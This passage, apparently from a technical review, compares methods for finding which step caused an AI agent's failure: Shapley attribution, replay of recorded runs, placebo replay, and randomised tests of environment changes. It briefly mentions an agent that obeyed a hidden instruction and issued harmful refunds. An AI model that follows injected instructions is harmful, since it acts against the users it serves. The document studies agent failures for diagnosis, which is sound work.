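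The rule can pick a step that has no influence when the rates are estimated. This cannot happen with exact rates, because the step after it always has the same effect and comes later. Mahale's artificial system has four steps, of which the first and third do nothing. The second retrieves a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and the fourth, a tool call, copies the retrieved value 90 per cent of the time and reverses it otherwise. The score is the average of the retrieved value and the tool call's value. In a run where both values are 1, the run-forward effects of the four steps are 0.50, 0.50, 0.05 and 0.05. If chance makes the third effect significant but not the fourth, the rule picks the third step, even though it does nothing.

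Mahale ran Shah's rule on 60 random runs of this system, and it picked the tool call every time. Mahale's preferred measure keeps the random numbers of all later steps the same, as in coupled sampling, and picks the step with the largest effect. That was the retrieval in 52 of the 60 runs. Shah's rule identifies where the outcome became inevitable, while Mahale's measure identifies the step whose own action made the most difference, so Mahale doesn't conclude that Shah's rule is wrong. A developer who wants to block harmful refunds at the last moment may need Shah's rule, but one who wants to know why the agent obeyed the hidden instruction needs Mahale's measure.

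### A failure that needs two mistakes

Neither the rule nor a list of single-step effects works well when a failure has two necessary causes. Suppose a run fails only if steps 1 and 2 both go wrong, and both did in the recorded run. When the agent resamples either step, that step goes wrong with probability 0.3, independently of the other. Resampling both steps gives a failure rate of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so their total effect is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91.

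The run-forward effects come out as follows.

- Resampling step 1 also resamples step 2. The failure rate falls to 0.09, an effect of 0.91.
- Resampling step 2 leaves the mistake at step 1 in place. The failure rate falls to 0.30, an effect of 0.70.

These add up to 1.61, more than the total of 0.91. Shah's rule picks only step 2, although the run would also have succeeded if step 1 had gone right. Taking each step's own share, as in the refund table, gives 0.21 and 0.70. These add up correctly but still put most of the blame on step 2, just because it came second.

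Shah's solution is the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a payoff among cooperating players. Let v(S) be the failure rate when the steps in the set S keep their recorded actions and the agent resamples the others. Here v is 0.09 with neither step kept, 0.30 with only one kept, whichever it is, and 1 with both kept. A step's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the failure rate across every order in which the steps' recorded actions could be restored.

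| Order | Step 1 adds | Step 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, then step 2 | 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 |
| Step 2, then step 1 | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 | 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 |
| Average | 0.455 | 0.455 |

Shah tested the software on an artificial system of this kind, with a third step that had no influence. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two necessary steps and about zero for the third, with a sum of 0.909. The nearly equal split is better evidence that the software works than the sum's closeness to 0.91, which is weak evidence on its own. The additions sum to v(all steps) − v(no steps) in any order, so the total would be about right even if the software had credited the wrong steps.

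Shah validates the method only on small synthetic systems like these, whose true answers are known in advance. This is a sensible way to find errors in the software, and Shah argues that every attribution method should be tested this way. But the steps in these systems are simple random draws, so the tests can't show how well the method works for a language model that reads its own history.

To compute v for step 2 alone, the software has to keep step 2's recorded action while resampling step 1. This causes no problem in the artificial system, because its two steps are independent, but it can with real agents. For example, a support agent might look up a different order when step 1 is resampled, and the recorded action "refund order 12" would then follow a page about order 15. That action is off-policy, and its effect may have little to do with the original failure.

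Shapley values also depend on what counts as one step. Suppose a failure needs two mistakes, and the agent would never repeat either if it tried again. Each step then has a Shapley value of 1/2. Now suppose the software logs the first step as two entries, choosing a tool and filling in a date, and getting either one right would have prevented the failure. The failure now needs three steps, so each has a value of 1/3. The second mistake's value has fallen even though the agent behaved the same way. Developers who compare agents by Shapley values therefore need to divide their runs into steps by the same rule.

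### Total and direct effects

All the effects so far are total effects. A researcher finds a step's direct effect by holding the agent's later actions at their recorded values. In Mahale's system, resampling the retrieval in the run where both values were 1 lowers the expected score by 0.50 if the later random numbers stay the same. Half of this drop is direct, because the retrieved value counts towards the score. The other half is mediated by the tool call, which copies the new value.

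An auditor can use direct effects to check whether a document influenced a loan decision on its own or only by prompting a further search. But holding later actions fixed can produce a run that would hardly ever happen. When the retrieval changes from 1 to 0, the tool call has only a 0.1 probability of still returning 1. Mahale therefore suggests reporting how plausible the fixed actions are in the runs where the resampled step changed. Average plausibility over all runs doesn't reveal the problem, because it is 0.5 however faithfully the tool call copies the retrieval.

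Direct and mediated effects can also cancel. In about one run in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieved value. With the same random numbers, it reverses any new value too, so the score is 0.5 whatever the agent retrieves. The retrieval then has a total effect of exactly zero, despite a direct effect of magnitude 0.25. A zero total effect in one run therefore does not prove that a step did nothing.

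When a step's direct effect and its effect through later steps (the mediated effect) oppose each other without fully cancelling, the mediated share of the total can exceed 100 per cent. Mahale gives the example of a retrieval that directly supports approving an application but also causes a later check to raise a flag. In a numerical version, the direct effect is −0.10 and the mediated effect is +0.40, for a total of +0.30. The mediated share is then 133 per cent, so ranking steps by this share would put the retrieval above a step whose effect is entirely mediated.

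Shah leaves direct effects for future work because it is difficult to share random numbers between two runs once their histories differ. Sharing them also controls only the model's randomness. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) reuses the model's random numbers in an agent run but has to infer the environment's randomness from the trace.

### The cost of testing every step

Suppose a run has 50 steps and a developer wants 100 continuations from each step, or 5,000 in total. If the continuations end at about step 50, as the original run did, the agent has to take about 127,500 steps to explain a single failure.

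Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for a 50-step run, which has about 10¹⁵ possible sets of steps. Shah instead samples random orders and pairs each with its reverse to reduce noise. Even so, 200 orders with 20 runs per set would require about 200,000 runs. Reusing results when a set recurs would lower that number, but Shah decided against it because the repeated values would make the confidence intervals too narrow.

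*Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) measured how precise such estimates are in practice. The agent was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Zhang took four steps from each of 43 runs and compared the original action at each step with four alternatives. Zhang ran 16 continuations for each action and repeated the experiment with new random numbers, for a total of 27,520 continuations.

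In the repeat, the confidence interval excluded zero for only 3 of the 172 steps. The median interval was 0.59 wide, more than half the range from certain failure to certain success. Effect sizes in the two experiments correlated fairly well (0.74), but their rankings correlated poorly (0.33). The rankings agreed better within individual runs, with a median rank correlation of 0.60, although ties made this impossible to calculate for 14 of the 43 runs. A few large effects can produce a high ordinary correlation even when the ranking of the small ones is mostly noise. So a developer who ranks 50 steps using 16 continuations each may find a step with a large effect, if there is one, but shouldn't trust the rest of the ranking.

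Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, reduce the cost by replaying only a random subset of steps. They need credit for individual steps in order to train search agents. A second model predicts the credit d for every step. The system then replays each step with a known probability q, running the original action and one alternative to the end, and records the difference D between their scores. The estimated credit is

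d + (S/q)(D − d)

where S is 1 if the system replayed the step and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the prediction is 0.2, the chance of replay is 0.25, and the original action would always score 1 and the alternative 0. The estimate is 0.2 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.4 when the system replays the step and 0.2 when it doesn't. The average is 0.25 × 3.4 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 1, which is the true credit.

Meng and colleagues checked this in an artificial environment where they could calculate the credit exactly. Replaying some steps reduced the typical error to about 0.066, from 0.116 for the predictions alone. The method suits training, which averages over many steps. It is less suitable for explaining one failure, because it can give a single step an estimated credit of 3.4, which no step can truly have.

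### Dividing credit between several agents

When several agents work together, a developer may want to know which agent to fix as well as which step. Liu and Li describe a method called C3 that keeps the conversation fixed up to one agent's message, samples alternative messages from that agent, and compares the group's results. This is the same kind of experiment as Shah's, with one agent's message as the step. It measures the effect of the message, including how the other agents responded to it.

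Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, separate those responses from the effect on the environment. In one of their simulations, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. The researchers estimate that it would have had an 82 per cent chance of succeeding if the clinician had overridden the assistant at step 10 and given drugs that raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation.

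They split this effect by imagining an intermediate case in which the patient received ventilation, but the clinician and the assistant later act as they would have after the drugs. The change from the recorded run to this case is the effect that passes through the agents' later decisions, which is 45.6 per cent of the total. The change from this case to the run with the drugs is the remaining 54.4 per cent, which comes from the patient's condition. They then use Shapley values to divide the first part between the clinician and the assistant.

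The order of these two moves matters, as it did in the two-mistake failure. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that the two parts don't always add up to the right total when both are measured from the recorded run. Like the counterfactuals for single outputs, their figures depend on an assumption about how random events would have turned out in the imagined runs. C3 doesn't need this assumption because it only estimates what tends to happen after each message.

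### Inferring causes from logs

Rerunning agents is expensive, so some researchers try to identify the step that caused a failure using only recorded runs. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, use causal discovery, which infers a graph of causes and effects from statistical patterns in data. Their algorithm describes each step by features such as its complexity, timing and consistency with the rest of the run. It then tests which features remain related after accounting for the others, infers which feature in each related pair is the cause, and ranks the steps by their estimated effect on the failure.

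This is guaranteed to find the true graph only with unlimited data and under three assumptions. The causal Markov assumption is that once we know a variable's direct causes, it is independent of everything except its own effects. Faithfulness rules out effects that cancel exactly, such as when a retrieval supports approval but also triggers a flag that counts equally strongly against it. The algorithm summarises the task, the settings and the state of the run in a list of numbers, and contextual sufficiency means that this summary captures whatever affects both the steps and the outcome. For example, a hard task can make an agent search longer and also make it fail, so if the summary misses the difficulty, the long search will look like a cause of the failure.

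To find the responsible agent, Ma and colleagues reverse the direction in which data flowed between agents and treat the result as a causal graph. Their own example doesn't support this, because when a data-collection agent passes incomplete data to an analysis agent, which then fails, the cause and the data both run from the first agent to the second. Reversed arrows help trace a failure back to its source, but they don't point from cause to effect. Removing the reversal lowered the method's accuracy in picking the right step from 36.2 to 28.1 per cent, but, as with hallucination detectors, a feature can improve prediction even if its causal interpretation is wrong.

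They tested the method on Who&When, a collection of 184 failures in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step.

| Method | Correct step, automatically generated systems | Correct step, hand-built systems |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Best language-model judge | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Ma and colleagues | 36.2% | 18.2% |

These figures are better than the alternatives but would still mislead a developer most of the time. They may also be imprecise, because Ma and colleagues tested on only a tenth of the collection, about 18 failures. The labels record people's judgements after reading a trace, and a rerun might show something different.

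Ma and colleagues also tried to repair 50 failed runs. GPT-4o used the method's diagnosis to rewrite the step the method had identified, and the agents continued from there. The success rate rose from 15.4 to 37.8 per cent, compared with 18.3 per cent after a random modification. This is the most useful evidence in their study because it involves an intervention. However, the two repairs differed in quality as well as location, since only GPT-4o's rewrite was a deliberate correction.

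In 30 failed runs, Zhang went back to the step where the agent had been least confident and replaced its action with the most successful of four alternatives. The success rate was 8.5 percentage points higher than after repeating the original action at that step, but only 3.3 points higher than after applying the same procedure at a random step, with a confidence interval from −2.1 to 13.3. Much of the gain may therefore have come from trying several actions and keeping the best, rather than from the choice of step. Ma and colleagues could separate these two explanations by asking GPT-4o to correct a randomly chosen step in the same way.

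## Can a run be restored and replayed well enough to confirm a cause?

To test whether a step caused a run to fail, a developer can restore the run to its state before that step, change the step, and let the agent continue. This procedure is called replay. If the agent now succeeds, that is good evidence that the step caused the failure only if the restored run matches the original up to that step and the agent would have failed again without the change.

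### What a replay has to restore

In the clinic-booking example, restoring the run to the point before the search involves more than restoring the conversation.

| | What has to match | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Instructions, messages and tool results | The agent no longer knows that Tuesday is free |
| Tool state | Logins, open pages, half-filled forms | The clinic's website shows a login screen |
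| Files and data | The calendar and the clinic's bookings | The calendar contains an entry from the first run |
| Time | The date and hour | "This week" means a different week |
| Other actors | What patients and staff have done | Another patient has taken the last appointment |

The context is the easiest part of a run to restore because it is only text. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SymTrace, a system that restores the context from logs.

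1. During the original run, record every request that the agents send to a model or a tool, every reply, and their order.
2. Restart the agents' software with the same task and settings. Whenever it sends a request, check that the request matches the recorded one, and return the recorded reply without contacting the model or tool. Stop if the requests don't match.
3. At the chosen step, make the change and reconnect the software to the live model and tools.

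A test of SymTrace used 536 failures from three multi-agent systems that perform web tasks. The original failure recurred in 68.0 per cent of attempts when the task was restarted from the beginning, and in 80.8 per cent when SymTrace replayed the run from the step that annotators had marked as the failure. The gain was 9.8 percentage points when SymTrace reused two or three recorded steps, as it did in 71 per cent of cases, and 25.7 points when it reused at least nine.

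Recorded replies restore what the agents have read, but not the changes they made to outside systems. Suppose an agent deleted a calendar entry before the chosen step. During replay, SymTrace returns the recorded message "entry deleted" without deleting anything, so the developer has to put the calendar into the right state separately. Luan and colleagues state this requirement, which matters for their own work because 70 of the 200 tasks they started from involved changing data on a website.

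### Why hosted models vary at temperature 0

At temperature 0, identical scores would produce identical text, but the scores can vary slightly when the model runs on a provider's servers. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions inside the network. When two tokens have almost equal scores, the rounding can change which one the program picks, and all the later text may then differ. This is more likely to happen in a longer run. Fixing the random seed doesn't help because the program isn't drawing random numbers.

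Luan and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Flash at temperature 0 throughout. In one case, three replays with identical histories ended in three different answers. The agents called no tools in between, so a changing website can't explain the difference. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. Website changes may have contributed to those failures, because everything was live.

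Despite this variation, the developer can still estimate a causal effect by keeping the history fixed and averaging over many continuations, but one successful rerun is weak evidence. The provider may also replace the model between the original run and the replay. Alternating between the two versions of the step keeps the comparison fair, as it does for prompts, but the developer still can't test the model that failed.

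### Live websites and irreversible actions

In another of Luan and colleagues' cases, Wikipedia's server answered the original request normally but rejected the same request during the replay with code 429 ("too many requests"). Replays can cause such errors, because testing one step a hundred times sends its requests a hundred times.

Storing a copy of every page from the original run helps only while the agent requests the same pages, and a successful correction often makes it request different ones. If the original agent searched only for Tuesday appointments and the corrected agent searches for Wednesday, the stored pages don't include the Wednesday results. A live request returns the appointments available now, which may differ from those available during the original run.

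Some actions can't be rerun faithfully. If the agent emailed a customer in the original run, the customer will still remember that email after the developer restores the database. Sending a different email then measures the effect of a second email rather than the effect of replacing the first. A developer can simulate the customer instead, but the estimate then depends on how closely the simulation matches real customers, including how they respond to messages none of them has received before.

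### One success in three attempts

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, score each step of a failed run by trying to repair it. A language model proposes K replacements for the step, with K = 3 in the main experiments. The score is

CRS(sᵢ) = max over k of 1[the run succeeds with replacement k at step i]

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The score is therefore 1 if any of the three replacements turns failure into success. It doesn't record whether one replacement worked or all three.

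They report 555 repairs in 1,299 failures, or 42.7 per cent.

| Benchmark | Failures | Repairs | How they determined the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 330 | 173 | Prediction |
| MBPP (code) | 488 | 201 | Running the code |
| SealQA Hard (web questions) | 146 | 32 | Prediction |
| MedBrowseComp (medical browsing) | 335 | 149 | Prediction |

Only the repairs on the code benchmark were tested by execution. For the other 354, a language model judged that the changed run would have ended in the right answer. (One passage in the appendix lists GSM8K among the executed benchmarks, but the main text and two other passages describe its outcomes as predicted.) These predictions can help choose which repairs to test, but they don't show what the agent would have done.

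The code row also contains an error. It lists 523 passes and 488 failures, which add up to 1,011, but it gives the total as 947. The benchmark has 974 problems. If the listed total and number of passes are correct, there were 424 failures and the repair rate was 47.4 per cent, not the reported 41.2.

A more basic problem is that the score, like the count of conversations with at least one helpful edit, does not control for chance. If replaying a failed run succeeds 10 per cent of the time, whatever happens at the step, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 27 per cent. The method also tests several steps in each run. In one of the paper's checks, it generated proposals for 825 steps in 100 maths runs, about eight per run. With three attempts at each of eight steps and the same 10 per cent success rate, the chance of at least one success would be 92 per cent.

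The same calculation applies to predicted outcomes if the predictor wrongly approves 10 per cent of useless repairs. Its mistakes on similar repairs are probably correlated, which would make the true figures lower. Bonagiri and colleagues could have measured the problem by also giving the unchanged steps three attempts.

Many failures on the code benchmark also seem easy to recover from without finding a cause. Self-Refine, which asks the model to criticise and rewrite its whole answer, repaired 80.3 per cent of failures. CausalFlow's repairs were smaller edits, but a small edit can work without correcting the original mistake.

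### What CausalFlow's validation covers

Bonagiri and colleagues manually reviewed 30 repairs from each of the two browsing benchmarks. After excluding unclear cases, they agreed with the automatic grade for 20 of 22 SealQA repairs and 25 of 29 MedBrowseComp repairs. If the grade was wrong in all eight unclear SealQA cases, agreement on SealQA would fall from 91 to 67 per cent. They do not report reviewing the 173 maths repairs. Reviewers could also judge only whether an edited run would plausibly have succeeded, because the agent never continued it.

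Another of their measures, CRS precision, is the share of flagged steps for which some replacement turns failure into success. A step is flagged only if a replacement did that, so precision should be 100 per cent, but the reported values range from 68 to 84 per cent. The precision check must therefore have differed from the original scoring in a way the definitions omit. If it tried the same repairs again, they failed the second time for 16 to 32 per cent of the flagged steps.

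The prompt that generates repairs also contains the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered the success rate of individual proposals by 21 percentage points on SealQA and 6 on MedBrowseComp. The rate barely changed in maths and rose by 6 points in code. Some of the repairs on the web questions therefore probably worked because the replacement step contained information that the agent had not found. Such a repair would show that the information was enough to make the run succeed, but not that the agent went wrong at the original step.

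### Replaying the original action

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, add the missing control. They ask a language model, the diagnoser, to read a failed run and name one step and one replacement action. They then restore the run, make the replacement, and let the original agent continue five times. They also restore the same step and keep the original action, again with five continuations. This is placebo replay. The score, which they call causal repair, is

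success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

Like the paraphrase baseline for a prompt edit, the placebo measures the change that the procedure produces by itself.

The runs take place in OpsWorld, a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents handle refunds, product recalls and stock. The same action in the same state always gives the same result. To restore a step, the software repeats every earlier action from the start and checks that each result matches the recorded one byte for byte. The software scores success by comparing the final refunds, emails and stock levels with the correct ones, so the score doesn't depend on a language model's grading.

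In one failed run, the agent had to work out a customer's compensation for late deliveries, pay it, and send an email. The diagnosers disagreed about what to change.

| Replacement | Success with replacement | Success with original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Step 34: look up a particular order (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
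| Step 42: refund a different amount (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Replaying the original refund at step 42 unchanged, as a placebo, led to success in three out of five runs. If the true rate is 60 per cent, a rule that requires at least one success in three replays would report a repair 94 per cent of the time even when nothing had changed. Comparison with the placebo also shows that the proposed replacement refund did harm, whereas without the placebo it would only have looked useless.

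The study covers 13 diagnosers and 62 failures, which averaged 66 steps. Grok 4.7 had the best result, and its replacements led to success in 55.8 per cent of continuations. After subtracting the placebo, its causal repair was 51.3 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 40 to 63. The lowest score was 32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant after correction for multiple tests, so the ranking is little help to a developer choosing a model. When Canale and Soulis split the failures randomly into halves and ranked the models on each, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.47.

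The models also didn't all run under the same conditions. The Claude models ran below maximum reasoning effort because they hit the output length limit. Raising both the effort and the limit improved Claude Haiku 5.5's score by 15.2 points, nearly as much as the gap between first and last place.

Diagnoses of individual failures were much less stable than the averages. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same 62 failures again, it chose the same step 74 per cent of the time, and its scores on individual failures changed by 21 points on average. With a reworded prompt, it chose the same step 71 per cent of the time, so the rewording added little to the ordinary variation between runs.

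### What the placebo leaves uncontrolled

Placebo replay shows whether replacing the action helped, but not that the diagnosis was needed to choose the replacement. Replacements that made the agent read something it had skipped had an average causal repair of 41.1 points, not far below the 46.5 for those that corrected a faulty action directly. Perhaps almost any relevant document would have helped at that step. Canale and Soulis could test this by inserting a randomly chosen lookup there.

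Luan and colleagues tried to repair 536 failed runs by looking for a suspicious step, giving the agents an instruction based on the symptom, and continuing from that step. This repaired 20.1 per cent of the failures, compared with 3.7 per cent for an intervention at a random step and 1.3 per cent at the last step. Restarting the whole task up to three times repaired 6.9 per cent. The advantage is large, but as they acknowledge, the targeted repair differs from the random one in both location and instruction. They report no success rate for replaying the suspicious step without an instruction, so we can't tell how many of the repaired runs would have recovered without one.

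### Which failures remain after filtering

Canale and Soulis kept only failures that usually recurred. Of their agents' 792 first attempts, 124 ended in a clean failure. They gave each failed task two more attempts and kept the 78 that failed again at least once. They then restored each run to just before its first irreversible action, replayed that action five times, and kept the 62 runs in which at most one continuation succeeded.

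This filter makes repairs easier to measure, because a run that often recovers by itself leaves less room for improvement. It also means the 51.3 points apply only to persistent failures.

Some serious causes will rarely get through the filter. Suppose an agent normally completes a task 92 per cent of the time, but one careless action lowers its chance to 40 per cent, a large effect of 52 percentage points. After one failure, the agent has only a 15 per cent chance of failing at least one of two fresh attempts. If the careless action is then replayed during calibration, the run is kept about 34 per cent of the time, so only about one in twenty such failures would remain in the study.

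Canale and Soulis also had trouble collecting usable failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, which passed about 92 per cent of the late-delivery tasks at the first attempt. Only three failures in 210 first attempts were persistent enough to reach calibration, and none qualified, because those runs succeeded 60, 80 and 80 per cent of the time when the original action was replayed. As agents improve, a larger share of their failures may be intermittent, and the current method can't score these. Studying them would require more continuations per step, since the aim would be to find where the probability of failure rises rather than where a certain failure becomes a success.

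Five continuations are also too few to identify persistent failures reliably, because a run with a true 30 per cent chance of recovery passes the calibration 53 per cent of the time. This may partly explain why the retained runs succeeded in only 3.5 per cent of calibration replays but in 27.7 per cent of later replays that started from random steps. Another likely reason is that a replay that starts early enough gives the agent a second chance to avoid the original mistake. A single recovery rate for the whole run would therefore be wrong for most steps, so the placebo has to start from the same step as the repair.

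OpsWorld is deterministic, which also rules out some kinds of failure. Its servers never reject a request for arriving too soon, and no colleague edits an order while the agent is reading it, so OpsWorld would not reveal an agent that handles such events badly. Canale and Soulis expect the method to work with any system that software can restore, such as a database or a virtual machine, but they haven't tested this. All 62 failures came from two of their three task types, and one small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of them.

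### An effective repair and the original cause

Even when a repair's effect is measured perfectly, the repair may not show where the failure began, as with the phone call that could have saved the clinic booking. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. A developer could repair the run by making the agent read the policy at step 5 or by correcting the amount at step 40. Both repairs would score well, but the amount was wrong because the agent had skipped the policy.

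When diagnosers chose the final step of a run, the replacement succeeded 90 per cent of the time, because these runs often lacked only one action at the end. The agent may have omitted that action because of something it overlooked much earlier. Forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to choose the last step of every run lowered its score from 45.2 to 28.1, so late repairs don't work for most failures. But when a late repair does work, a diagnoser can score well without looking for an earlier cause.

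The best time to intervene also depends on what the agent will do afterwards. Canale and Soulis had five models supervise the same failures live, with one chance to replace an action before it became irreversible. GPT-6.1 Sol's causal repair was 30.6 points, 14.5 points lower than when it diagnosed the finished runs. It usually intervened early by making the agent read something, and the agent could then repeat its mistake. For example, even if the policy is the right thing to read, the repair fails if the agent misapplies it at step 40.

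Comparing the placebo with one more set of runs, in which the agent also redoes the chosen step, could help to measure the original action's contribution. The difference in failure rate between the two sets is that step's own share, as in the refund example for Causal Agent Replay. In the policy example, suppose the agent reads the policy 80 per cent of the time when it redoes step 5, and almost always enters the wrong amount when it hasn't read the policy. Step 5 would then have a large share and step 40 a small one, even though replacing the action at either step could repair the run.

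Deleting a step tests whether the run needed it. *TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes a step from a successful run, along with any later actions it made possible, and executes the remaining recorded actions. If the task still succeeds, the step is labeled redundant. This test can't assess steps that only gather information. If we delete the step in which an agent reads a calendar, the recorded booking still goes through, although the agent would not have known which day to book. *TrajEvolve* therefore labels all such steps necessary without testing them.

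If a run fails after a step is deleted, that doesn't prove the step was necessary either. In their example, an agent goes to a cabinet, opens it, walks to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet, and takes the clothes. Deleting only the return trip makes the run fail, but the agent needed that trip only because it had made a pointless trip to the bathroom.

An attempted repair can even turn a failed run into a successful one without correcting any mistake. One of Luan and colleagues' tasks asked how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago between 2014 and 2023. The agents never found the weather records, but after a full restart they answered 30 per cent, admitting that they were relying on general historical patterns. The checker accepted the answer. A checker that tests only the final answer can't distinguish such a guess from an answer reached by fixing the mistake.

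### What human labels measure

Because replay is difficult, most tests of failure diagnosis compare a method's answer with a human label. Ma and colleagues did this with the Who&When collection. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced that collection. The best method in that paper identified the responsible agent correctly 53.5 per cent of the time but the decisive step only 14.2 per cent of the time. Some methods did worse than random choice.

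Low accuracy might mean that models are poor at finding causes, or that people and models apply different definitions of a decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found evidence of the second in the collection they built from customer-service tasks. In most of its failures, the agent stopped before finishing. No action had made success impossible, so by convention they marked the point where the agent stopped. On three sets of runs from Llama models, a rule that always chose the last step, whatever the run contained, was right 67, 88 and 96 per cent of the time.

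They also told one language-model judge about this convention, and its accuracy rose from 41 to 85 per cent on one set and from 5 to 31 per cent on another. The judge read the same runs each time, so much of its earlier error came from using a different definition.

For each failure, Naagarajan and Streif also looked for a step that made success impossible. They applied the correct actions to a fresh database to find the desired final state. They then searched for the agent's first change after which those actions could no longer produce that state. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1 per cent) had such a step. In these cases, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

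This test is stricter than a repair. A refund to the wrong customer might make the desired state unreachable, while an agent that stops early can usually still be rescued. The share of failures containing a step that made the desired state unreachable ranged from zero for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on airline tasks to 87.4 per cent for GPT-4.1 on telecoms tasks. Looking for one decisive step therefore makes more sense for some collections of failures than for others.

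The last-step shortcut doesn't explain the results on Who&When. The figures of 67 to 96 per cent, which Canale and Soulis cite as a finding about existing collections, come from the three Llama sets. On the hand-built systems in Who&When, always naming the last step is right 12 per cent of the time. On the automatically generated systems, the best simple rule is to name the first step, which is right 16 per cent of the time. The best published methods reach 28 per cent on the hand-built systems and 52 per cent on the generated ones, so they must be using something in the runs besides position. But the best original result for the hand-built systems was 8.8 per cent, which is lower than the last-step rule's.

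In Luan and colleagues' study, three annotators looked for the earliest step that the record showed to be faulty and that a developer could act on. All three chose the same step in 74 per cent of failures, and at least two did in 96 per cent. This agreement shows that they applied the definition consistently, but only an intervention can show whether changing the step would have changed the outcome.

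The model that agrees most often with other diagnosers can also rank lower on causal repair. In ReplayRCA, GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other diagnosers on 87 per cent of the failures, more than any other model, but came eighth in causal repair. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between agreement and causal repair was 0.43. With so few models and such uncertain scores, the exact figure means little, but it does not support substituting agreement for replay.

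Some systems combine judgements with interventions. DoVer, as Bonagiri and colleagues describe it, reads the log of a failed multi-agent run to form a hypothesis about the cause, then tests it by changing the run and continuing it. This requires software that can save and restore the agents' state. According to Canale and Soulis, AgenTracer uses replay to create labels for training a diagnostic model, and also uses fault injection, which means deliberately adding errors to runs.

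When researchers inject an error into a run, they know where it is. If the run succeeds reliably without the error and fails with it, the error caused the failures. But the agent might never make that error on its own, and the error may be easier to find than a natural mistake that developed over several steps. A diagnostic model trained on injected errors still needs testing on natural failures, with the original action replayed at each step it identifies.

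## Can changing the environment before a run give a valid estimate for an agent?

To find out whether a clearer instruction or a better website would help an agent, a developer can prepare two versions, assign each new run to one of them at random, let every run finish, and compare the outcomes. This avoids most of the difficulties of replay because the developer doesn't have to restore an old run or match a recorded history.

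### What random assignment identifies

Suppose a clinic wants to know whether adding a "show whole week" button to its website would help booking agents. Let Z be 1 if a run gets the site with the button and 0 if it gets the old site, and let Y be 1 if the run ends in a booking. The effect is

E[Y | do(Z = 1)] − E[Y | do(Z = 0)]

Chance alone decides which site each run gets, so the difference between the two observed booking rates is an unbiased estimate of this effect. Agents may behave quite differently on the two sites, but that isn't a problem. The expected outcome on site z is

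E[Y | do(Z = z)] = Σ P(t | do(Z = z)) Y(t)

where t runs over every possible trace and Y(t) is its outcome. Each finished run is a random draw from these traces. The agent has already reacted to the button and the site to the agent, so the developer doesn't have to work out what would have followed from a change at step two.

The result is the total effect of the assigned version of the site. It doesn't show which step produced the effect, which is a question for step attribution. The effect may have come from agents clicking the button, or the words "whole week" may have led them to try other days. Comparing agents that clicked with agents that didn't won't show which, because an agent already looking for other days would be more likely to click. To separate the two explanations, the clinic could test a third version with the words but no button.

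The result doesn't explain any one past run either. As in the example of the man with stomach pain, two average rates don't determine what would have happened in a single case.

### How many runs it takes

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the 5 per cent level, a developer needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

runs per version, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. For a change from 50 to 55 per cent this gives about 1,560. The usual test needs slightly more, so the developer should plan for about 1,570 runs per version, or 3,140 in total. A change from 50 to 70 per cent needs only about 90 per version.

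The 1,570 runs are less informative if they repeat a few tasks many times. Suppose the developer spreads them over 50 tasks, and the button's effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points. The chance of detecting an average effect of five points across tasks of this kind then falls from 80 to about 60 per cent. More runs of the same 50 tasks would help only a little, for the same reason that Helm and Priebe needed more wordings rather than more repetitions.

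### Shuffling the products in a mock shop

Shopping is a convenient test because an agent's choice is easy to record. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES. Before each run, the software randomly shuffles the products' positions, changes their prices, ratings and review counts, and adds labels such as "Sponsored". The agent then picks a product. The main analysis covers 3,756 to 3,953 choices for each of three models.

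They estimate the effects with a conditional logit model, in which the probability of choosing product i is

P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

and Vᵢ adds up the contributions of the product's position, labels, price, rating and reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. A label that adds β to Vᵢ multiplies the odds of choosing the product by exp(β). For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label adds 1.06, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9. A product with a 10 per cent chance has odds of 1 to 9, so the label raises its chance to 24.3 per cent.

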